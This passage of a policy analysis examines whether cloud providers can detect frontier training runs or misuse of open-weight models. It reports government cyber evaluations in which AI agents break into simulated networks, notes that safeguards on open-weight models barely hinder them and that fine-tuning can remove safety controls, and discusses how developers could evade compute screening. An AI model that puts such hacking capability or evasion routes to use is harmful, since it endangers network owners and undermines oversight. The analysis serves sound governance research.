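The experiments used no more than eight chips in one machine, about a four-thousandth of the number in a frontier run. Larger runs should be easier to recognise because they need more communication between chips, but nobody has tested that. The method also depends on readings that the customer can't alter. On a bare machine, where the customer controls the operating system, the provider would need measurements taken outside that system, such as the power entering the server.

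About 3 per cent of the jobs that weren't training set off a false alarm. For a provider with 10,000 such jobs, that would mean about 300 false alarms. The detector would still be useful if the provider tested only its 50 largest customers, because it would then have one or two false alarms and could ask those customers what they were doing.

Reinforcement learning may blur the distinction. During this stage of training, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which is inference, and updates its parameters in between. Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning among the kinds of ordinary training they list. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identified reliable classification of this sort, even when customers try to game it, as an unsolved problem. It remains unsolved for mixed work on thousands of chips.

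### Hidden owners and resellers

A developer can hide its identity behind a shell company, but training a frontier model still takes a large order, and the provider will notice that an unknown company wants 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim's profiles would flag some of these customers based on their finances. They might have flagged Aolani, which planned a cluster for ByteDance far beyond its own apparent means.

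Egan and Heim accept that well-funded groups will keep trying to disguise their ownership. They suggest that officials investigate large customers themselves, which is feasible while there are so few. But this can be slow even with one conspicuous company. The US investigation of Megaspeed took about two years to lead to a blacklisting.

Resellers cause a different problem because the provider's contract is with the reseller, not the company using the chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, providers would have to verify both buyers and end users if the Remote Access Security Act passes and BIS writes rules under it. Providers can also get some evidence of how the chips are used from their own network traffic. Data moves constantly among all the chips when one customer is training a model on the whole cluster, but mostly within small groups of chips when a reseller has hundreds of small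 customers. Heim and colleagues note that a provider can tell from such traffic which chips are working on the same job, even when it can't tell what the job is.

### Runs divided between providers

A developer could also do what the banks' customers did and split a run among several providers, one after another or at the same time. A tenth of a 10²⁶-operation run would still take 3,200 chips and cost $14 million. A provider would notice an order of that size, but it would no longer obviously be a frontier run.

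Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect a training run split into smaller jobs if providers reported large jobs to a central body. For each job, the provider would compare three quantities with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three limits would count as training, and a job above only one or two as possible training. The central body would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs at different providers that exchange a lot of data. Disguising the jobs doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs.

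The limit on operations per second is meant to catch customers who keep every job small. Seferis and Fist aim to slow a secret run rather than make it impossible, so that it takes three years or more and the frontier has moved on by the time it finishes. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that means investigating any customer who uses more than about 2,700 H100s over a long period.

Their argument is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) found that a large and growing number of companies supply computing for generative AI, and that some buyers use several of them. Most of these suppliers probably couldn't host a whole frontier run, but they could host part of one divided among providers, so the central body would have to receive reports from them too.

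Seferis and Fist also assume that false alarms take little effort to handle because so few companies can afford frontier training. But they suggest treating any job above 10²⁴ FLOP as possible training, so that the central body can add the pieces together. A job of that size costs about $1.4 million. Far more companies can afford that than $140 million, and somebody would have to check them all.

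If a developer splits a training run across several cloud providers, each provider sees only its own part unless they share reports. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that detection would then be challenging, but that it is unclear how likely developers are to try this. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information but warned that US antitrust law might restrict exchanges between competitors. They recommended that the government issue guidance on this, and noted that US authorities had already approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

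The method of Seferis and Fist fails if the parts of a run hardly need to communicate. Developers usually put the chips in one building because ordinary training requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, but newer methods need much less. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that the cost of training across many small sites rises steeply as runs approach frontier scale, and recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and protecting whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position, and warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

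Honest developers may also make detection harder. Epoch AI expects they may spread training over more clusters once making runs longer stops helping. Seferis and Fist treat heavy traffic between a training job and the outside world as suspicious, but such traffic will be less suspicious if large companies routinely train across several sites.

A rival could also rent chips abroad only for its smaller jobs and keep its own chips for the frontier training run. No foreign provider would then see any part of that run. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold partly for this reason.

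### Encrypted computing and private data centres

Some chips, including the H100, can run a customer's work in a protected area that even the provider can't read. This "confidential computing" hides mainly code and data, which providers don't inspect anyway, so it isn't a serious obstacle to recognising a training run. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can measure the power they draw.

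The protected area could even help with oversight. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use it to prove a particular fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

A much larger gap is that cloud providers cannot screen companies that train models on their own chips. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI will soon have about 1.44 million chips in operation. Its predecessor, xAI, carried out the largest known training run, for Grok 4, in its own data centre, so screening by cloud providers would have missed it.

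Heim and colleagues would close the gap by treating a company that supplies its own computing as a provider, with the same duty to keep records. Egan and Heim thought this would probably require new legal authority. The company would also be reporting on itself, with no separate business to check its figures. Rahman notes that frontier-scale data centres are too large to hide from satellites and electricity companies, so officials could at least find the site, though they couldn't tell from a satellite photograph what the chips were doing.

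The gap matters less for a policy aimed at a rival that rents chips because it can't buy them. Even then, cloud screening doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle or make domestically.

### Does a large bill still point to an advanced model?

Screening by computing power makes sense only if computing power indicates what a model can do. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, argues that three developments are weakening this connection. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the computing used to train a model, and more pre-training reliably produced a better one.

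Some kinds of training now improve a model much more per operation than others. OpenAI's o1, probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, scored 77 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, though o1 also spent more time on each answer. The extra training probably took less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training.

Developers also use a lot of computing that the usual counts leave out. They train separate "reward models" to judge a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They generate artificial training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computing as pre-training. They also distill small models from large ones, usually without counting the computing used for the large one. Tools such as web search or a place to run code also let a model do more, and adding them takes no training.

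Much of this criticism applies to laws that count the operations in one model's training run. It applies less to Egan and Heim's scheme, which counts everything a customer rents. If a developer rents chips to train a reward model or generate data, those chip-hours appear on the same bill as pre-training. A developer that moves half its computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning has the same total as before.

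The total computing a customer rents is a misleading guide to the capability of its model when someone else has already done the pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, and took about a fifth as much computing as pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. Because DeepSeek has published V3, another developer could download it and rent chips only for the reinforcement learning. That would take roughly 560,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the computing in a 10²⁶-operation run.

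Epoch AI still considers computing power useful for choosing which developers to examine, and suggests then testing their models directly. Developers decide roughly how much computing power to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. New abilities will also probably keep appearing first in the models that use the most computing power.

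That may be enough for a government tracking who is advancing the frontier. But it would have to investigate orders worth about $1.1 million to catch the developer that started from DeepSeek-V3, and ordinary companies place orders of that size to run their own products.

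## Can a cloud provider recognise the small jobs that matter for misuse?

Jobs that serve misuse are usually too small and too ordinary for a cloud provider to recognise. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack doesn't have to train one, because a developer has already done so and published the parameters. They only have to adapt or run the model, and can often do either on one rented server within a few days.

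Attackers already use freely available AI. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a command line.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it and remove its safety controls, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hackers may not need to do so. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop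 attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

Adaptation matters more when the developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

### What it costs to adapt a model

A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed for fine-tuning:

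FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running a model takes about a third as many operations. A model's size also determines how much memory it needs:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Suppose the small company with the legal documents has 10 million tokens of them, or roughly 7.5 million words. The table shows what one pass through the documents would cost on H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour. It includes two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of the first, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the size of the second.

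| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory needed to run it at 4 bits per parameter | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 billion | 17 gigabytes | 1.4 chip-hours, $3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | 13 chip-hours, $27 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 118 chip-hours, $236 |

These are rough estimates. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the chip time needed. Repeated passes, failed attempts and waiting for data increase it. Fine-tuning can need much more memory than running a model, so a customer might have to rent dozens of chips for a short time to adapt Kimi K3.

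An experiment from early 2025 suggests that the estimate for the smallest model is about right. A team from Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 hard problems with worked solutions written by a larger model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 7 chip-hours, or $14 in rent. Epoch AI lists the resulting model, s1-32B, at 60 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 47 per cent for the original. Part of the improvement comes from using more computation on each answer, because s1-32B reasons at greater length before it answers.

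Teams that want a polished product spend more. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 763 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which would cost about $1,500 at the same rent, and 17,200 chip-hours of fine-tuning, which would cost about $34,000. A misuser who wants one narrow ability can probably spend less than a team whose model must do many things well.

Further training can also add hacking skill. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Few misusers could afford to repeat a developer's whole training programme, but they don't need to once the developer publishes the result.

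### What it costs to run an attack

Hacking agents work for hours and read and write far more text than a person chatting with a model. AISI tests them partly on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run and averaged the results of ten runs.

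At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the cheaper runs did not complete the attack. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier.

Kimi K3 came closer. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When a model succeeds only sometimes, the average cost of a success is:

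cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If we assume that Kimi K3 cost as much per run as GLM-5.2, one success would cost about $460. Against a real company, the nine failed attempts could matter more than the money because they might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had included a path for an attacker to find.

In November 2026, AISI tested closed models on a harder network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

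OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The $168 is an estimated price for using OpenAI's model, not for renting chips. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, so an ordinary customer can't download it and run it on a rented server. AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

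The figure still gives a sense of scale. At $2 per chip-hour, $168 would rent a server with eight H100s for about ten and a half hours. If an open-weight model of the same ability cost as much to run, a provider would see one server in use for less than half a day.

| Test | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | Partial attack | $1.19 per run |
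| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 of 32 steps on average | $46 per run |
| Firefox | GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | Working attacks on six versions | About $1,000 per attack |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Success in every completed run | $429 median |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Success in every run | $168 median |

These costs can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ too much in difficulty. But even the most expensive test, the Firefox attack, cost only about $1,000, while renting the chips for a frontier training run would cost $140 million.

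All of these results concern hacking, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber tests to other abilities. Someone seeking a model's advice on biology might use much less computing than a hacking agent, since a long conversation contains far fewer than 100 million tokens. The harder part of a biological attack is likely to be the laboratory work, which doesn't appear in any cloud provider's records.

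### How far open-weight models are behind

An open-weight model may be able to do within a year what only a closed model can do today. Evaluators usually measure this lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
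| AISI, long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, overall ability, January to May 2026 | The best available | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, overall ability, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months |

AISI's short tasks come from a set of 70, which range from tasks a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, which doesn't continue that trend, though Epoch AI uses different tests. The four-month figure for overall ability comes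 from an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

Measuring the lag in months also hides differences in reliability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. Kimi K3 did it only three months later, but it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 was further behind on a public test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of a target, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

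If the October lag of 6 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking around the middle of 2027. This projection is based on very few models, and AISI cautioned that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Models that fit on a single consumer machine are further behind. Epoch AI's estimate in the table's last row is for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on the PhD-level science questions, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored about seven months earlier, in December 2024. By July 2025, the best score had risen to 87 per cent, achieved by Grok 4.

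Home machines may lag further behind the frontier on long tasks. At a 2026 conference, the engineer Ahmad Osman forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, an estimate he called conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model from February 2026. By that forecast, a home machine would be nearly two years behind the frontier, close to Toner's "couple of years".

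### What the provider would have to recognise

Rahman and Tajdari's detector can use power readings to distinguish training from inference, but training a model on legal documents puts much the same load on the chips as training one on malicious code. The provider would need to see the data to tell them apart.

Even a provider that could read a customer's data might not be able to tell whether a job was misuse. AISI's testers had a model break into a simulated company network, and Epoch AI's researchers had one build working attacks on Firefox that they did not intend to use. In both cases, the model's commands would look criminal to someone reading them. To learn otherwise, the provider would have to ask who was running the job and why. Security companies do similar work every day for clients who pay them to look for weaknesses.

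A provider could look for a combination of signs, such as a new account, an unusual payment method, a download of a model known for its use in hacking, and a lot of traffic to other companies' networks. Some misusers would match, but so would some innocent customers, so the test is less useful the rarer misusers are.

Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are misusers. Its test catches 90 per cent of misusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other customers.

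- **True alarms:** 90 per cent of 10 is 9.
- **False alarms:** 1 per cent of 999,990 is about 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,100 points to a misuser. If a first look at each alarm takes two hours, the provider needs about 20,000 hours, or 11 people working for a year, to find nine of the ten misusers. If the provider cut off every flagged account without checking, it would shut out 10,000 innocent customers.

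A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about eight true alarms and 100 false ones, few enough for people to investigate. But the second test would need new evidence, such as the customer's identity or the contents of the job, because another program run on the same billing records would probably flag many of the same innocent customers.

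The result also depends on the invented number of misusers. With 1,000 misusers among the million customers, the original test would produce 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. That might justify checking the alarms, especially if a provider can start with the most suspicious cases. The example therefore shows that a test that sounds accurate can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, but it doesn't prove that screening small customers is useless.

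This problem doesn't arise with frontier training because so few customers can attempt it. If a provider had 40 such customers, one person could spend two weeks checking each of them and finish in less than two years, without using a statistical test.

### Who else falls under a low threshold

A government could try to catch misuse in small jobs by lowering the amount of computing that triggers a check. The threshold would have to be below about 500 chip-hours to cover the Firefox attack, and below 7 to cover a fine-tuning job like the one behind s1-32B. A student training a model for a thesis, a hospital adapting a model to its medical notes, or a shop running a customer chatbot can easily use more than that.

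Egan and Heim set a high threshold to avoid this, and they left the computing used to run finished models for a possible later policy. They also argued that their scheme did not require sacrificing privacy, since providers already have the usage figures. That argument depends on the high threshold, because it works only when the amount of computing is itself the warning sign. A provider can infer almost nothing about a customer's purpose from an amount as small as 500 chip-hours.

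To learn more, the provider would have to collect identity documents from many people or inspect their jobs. A store of passport copies and home addresses would attract thieves, and a list of who ran which model could expose a journalist or a company's unreleased product. Inspecting jobs would also undo the privacy that is one of the main attractions of open-weight models. AISI notes that users can host these models privately, so that no data goes back to the developer. If a hospital chose such a model to protect its patients' records, its cloud provider might still have to read them.

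The checks would be harder for some customers than for large companies with legal departments and registration numbers. A student or a new business in a poor country, for example, may lack the documents that a foreign provider expects. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Qi Haotian makes the related argument that policies focused narrowly on restriction could raise barriers for developing economies. Qi wants controls to concentrate on clearly defined high-risk uses.

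A misuser can also buy chips instead of renting them through the cloud. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model like Qwen2.5-32B. Better models need more expensive hardware. The blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run one of the smaller "flash" models in the GLM family costs $5,000 to $15,000, which is a lot for a student but affordable for a criminal group that expects to steal millions. Buying a few gaming chips is no more revealing than a small rental. In the same collection of essays, O'Hanlon observes that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes ordinary arms control easier.

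A threshold low enough to catch the small jobs that matter for misuse would also cover many harmless customers, and it would still miss misusers willing to buy their own hardware. A government could reduce the harm to privacy by requiring only a quick identity check, but it would learn less about what each customer was doing.

### What identity checks could still achieve

Supporters of screening can reply that it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't recognise misuse. If every customer has to prove who they are, some would-be attackers may give up or make mistakes while trying to hide. When investigators trace an attack to a rented server, they can ask the provider who was renting it at the time. Using records this way largely avoids the false-alarm problem, because nobody has to pick out the attacker in advance and investigators need information about only one customer.

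It is uncertain how much this would deter misuse. A careful attacker can pay with someone else's card, show forged documents or break into a legitimate customer's account, and the records would then lead to the wrong person. Attackers can also rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require checks. The checks should work better against impulsive or inexperienced people, who may also be the people AI helps most, since skilled attackers could already do much of the work themselves.

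Screening also has a better chance of catching large campaigns. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, describes hundreds or thousands of agents searching for weaknesses in parallel. Running that many agents takes sustained inference, which can produce a noticeable bill.

Suppose a group makes one attempt on each of 1,000 company networks in a month. The cost depends heavily on the model.

| Cost of one attempt | Total for 1,000 attempts | What the total would rent for 30 days |
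|---|---|---|
| $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones) | $1,190 | Less than one H100 |
| $46 (GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones) | $46,000 | 32 H100s |
| $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | $168,000 | 117 H100s |

The last row again assumes an open-weight model that costs as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra. A provider would hardly notice the cheapest campaign. The other two are too large for most home set-ups, and an attacker running either one would be among a much smaller group of customers.

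That improves the odds of finding the attacker. In the invented example, suppose that only 2,000 of the million customers spend more than $40,000 a month, including one of the ten misusers. Applied only to those 2,000, the same test would give about 20 false alarms and have a 90 per cent chance of catching the large misuser. A provider could look into 21 alarms by hand, and could reasonably ask customers who spend that much what the chips are for. The nine smaller misusers would go unnoticed, and the large one could try to avoid notice too by dividing its work among many accounts or providers.

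Renting also matters more for the strongest open-weight models, since few people can run them at home. Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3's parameters, as TechInformed confirms, but holding them in memory at 4 bits each would take 44 RTX 5090s or three servers with eight H100s each. An attacker without that much hardware has to rent it, buy access from a company that runs the model for customers, or use a weaker model. Until equally capable models can run on home hardware, identity checks in the cloud could make the strongest models harder to use anonymously. Osman forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on a single gaming chip by late 2027, and people who run it on their own chip will then have no provider to identify them.

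## Does refusing to rent keep a rival behind?

Refusing to rent AI chips to Chinese companies probably sets them back. The delay could be about a month if they lose a little computing power from every project, or most of a year if they lose the clusters they use to train their best models.

The argument for refusal rests on four claims:

1. Rented chips are a large share of the computing that Chinese developers can use.
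2. Computing limits how good a model they can train and how many people they can serve.
3. They can't quickly replace the rented chips.
4. The resulting delay is worth its cost to the United States and its partners.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party supports refusing to rent. Its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as calling advanced chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The advocacy group FDD Action wants to go further than the November rule. Its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill that would extend export controls to remote access. The document also calls for a ban on access by Chinese-controlled companies and for cloud providers to check their customers.

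### How much of China's computing is rented?

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026, a share that could reach 32 per cent by 2027. Two-thirds of the rental demand goes to Southeast Asia.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes rented chips, fits the 23 per cent figure well. But its 90 per cent range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so King's lower figure of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would be 37 per cent of the total at the low end and 14 per cent at the high end.

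A national percentage may understate how much the rented chips matter. They include Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't lawfully buy. These are often in a single cluster large enough for a frontier training run, such as Tencent's in Japan. But ByteDance planned to use its Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers around the world, and losing that part of its capacity would have little effect on its best model.

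European companies also rent to Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported that the British cloud company Nscale has about $3 billion of such leases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one lease, Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. Even if each chip is only as fast as a B200, the total is about 18 times the November rule's limit.

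### How far behind are Chinese models, and is computing the reason?

In tests during 2026, the best published Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind American ones. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on one simulated attack, but it was much less reliable. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers in either country have not published.

A shortage of computing would explain a gap of this size. About seven times as much AI computing power stands in the United States as in China. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* gives a similar ratio for spending, with China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the US level. The earlier formula turns such a ratio into a delay:

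delay in years = log(7) ÷ log(a × g)

Here *g* is the yearly growth of frontier training runs, and *a* is the yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed ability. The delay is six months with the latest central estimates (*a* × *g* = 50) and nine months with the older value of 13.5. The six-month result agrees with the tests, but this is weak evidence because a country's stock of chips is only a rough guide to the size of its largest training run.

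Computing power also limits how many people a Chinese company can serve. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, came close to its server limit and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity.

The strongest objection is that a sevenfold shortage of computing seems to put China only about half a year behind. If so, losing another quarter of its computing should delay it far less. The table applies the same formula to cuts of different sizes, assuming that a rival's largest training run shrinks by the percentage shown.

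| Cut in the rival's largest training run | Extra delay if a × g is 50 | Extra delay if a × g is 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 per cent (rented share in 2026) | 0.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 32 per cent (possible share in 2027) | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| Two-thirds | 3.4 months | 5 months |
| Nine-tenths | 7 months | 11 months |

If Chinese developers spread the loss of rented chips evenly over everything they do, refusing to rent to them delays them by about a month. The delay is much longer if their largest runs depend on rented clusters and they have no similar clusters at home. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity, which would put the effect in the lower half of the table.

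The delay could also grow. Suppose American frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, but Chinese runs grow only threefold because companies can't rent additional chips. With *a* at 10, the gap would widen by about 1.6 months every year. The formula also leaves out experiments. Developers need computing power to find better training methods, so a long shortage could slow their research in a way that a cut to one training run would not.

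### Can distillation make up for missing chips?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. Training s1-32B took only 1,000 worked solutions from a larger model and about 7 chip-hours.

Buying the answers is cheap. AISI's hacking tests used up to 100 million tokens for about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, so a billion tokens would cost $850 at that average rate. Companies charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, but even at 30 times that rate, the bill would be about $25,000. A Chinese company could do this without renting a chip, using only accounts with an American chatbot or programming interface, which it may be able to open through intermediaries.

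Distillation therefore weakens the claim that computing limits what a developer can train. In the formula, it raises *a* for developers who are behind. If distillation raised *a* to 50, the top of Ho's range, a sevenfold shortage of computing would set them back about four months instead of six.

But a developer that relies on distillation has to wait for the stronger model to come out, so the method works well for staying close behind a leader but poorly for overtaking one. The developer also needs a capable base model of its own, and it still needs chips to serve customers. American developers can hinder distillation by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the reasoning behind their models' answers.

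### Where else could Chinese companies get chips?

Chinese factories can't soon replace the chips that foreign cloud companies refuse to rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

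Garcia Herrero estimates that two recent Chinese chips, from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon, perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. Replacing 670,000 rented H100s would therefore take between 1.5 million and 2.7 million such chips. The chipmaker SMIC would have to make them on production lines that phone and car companies also want to use.

Lawful chip imports have hardly helped China so far. Washington has licensed sales of the H200 to China, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that they brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia said the licences hadn't attracted much interest. This casts some doubt on the view that Chinese companies are desperate for chips, though Beijing's policy may partly explain the low sales. According to Tom's Hardware, China has banned foreign AI chips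 from state-funded data centres.

Smuggling is a larger source of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. It also found a suspicious gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price Megaspeed paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips.

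A company that can't rent chips might still be able to afford smuggled ones. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. If a server holds eight chips and runs for five years, that comes to about $9.70 per chip-hour before electricity, buildings and staff. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. A buyer would therefore pay at least a third more than it paid in rent, and would have to pay upfront. Matching ByteDance's 36,000-chip plan would take 4,500 servers, which would cost $15 billion at that price, and it isn't clear that dealers could supply so many.

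Some rented computing also remains outside the rule. A Chinese company can rent just under 758 H100s from each of many unconnected sites. Replacing the ByteDance cluster this way would take more than 100 sites, which could still answer users' questions but would be impractical for a single training run. Chinese companies can apparently also rent in the United States. Asian data centres that lose Chinese tenants are now looking for American ones, so Chinese and American customers could in effect swap locations.

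None of these alternatives looks able to replace several hundred thousand rented chips within a year. So the claim that China can't quickly replace them is fairly strong for now, especially for large clusters of the newest chips.

### What changes if a rival loses training or inference?

Inference capacity determines how many people and machines can use a model. If a Chinese company loses rented chips that it uses only to answer customers' questions, its best model is as good as before, but fewer people can use it through the company. This doesn't widen the gap between the best models, though a government might still want it, for example to limit how many hacking agents a rival can run at once or to keep business for American companies.

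Inference is also easier than training to move to Chinese hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run some popular models but are only beginning to train them. Answering a question occupies a few chips for a short time, whereas a large training run needs thousands working together for months.

Still, losing rented inference chips can slow training if the company chooses to replace them with its own training chips. Suppose it trains on 60,000 H100-equivalents at home and rents 40,000 abroad to serve its customers. When it loses the rented chips, it can turn customers away and keep training on all 60,000. Or it can use 40,000 of its own chips to keep its customers, which leaves 20,000 for training. Its largest training run then shrinks by two-thirds, and according to the table above, the company falls three to five months further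 behind.

Reinforcement learning mixes the two jobs even more closely, so a ban on rented inference could slow this part of training too.

Refusing to serve Chinese companies does little to stop Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. A German company can download Kimi K3 and run it for German customers on rented Nvidia chips. The November rule covers computing supplied to or for Chinese-headquartered companies, so it doesn't seem to apply here. Moonshot AI might earn nothing from this, but its model would still reach those users.

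### Is the delay worth its price?

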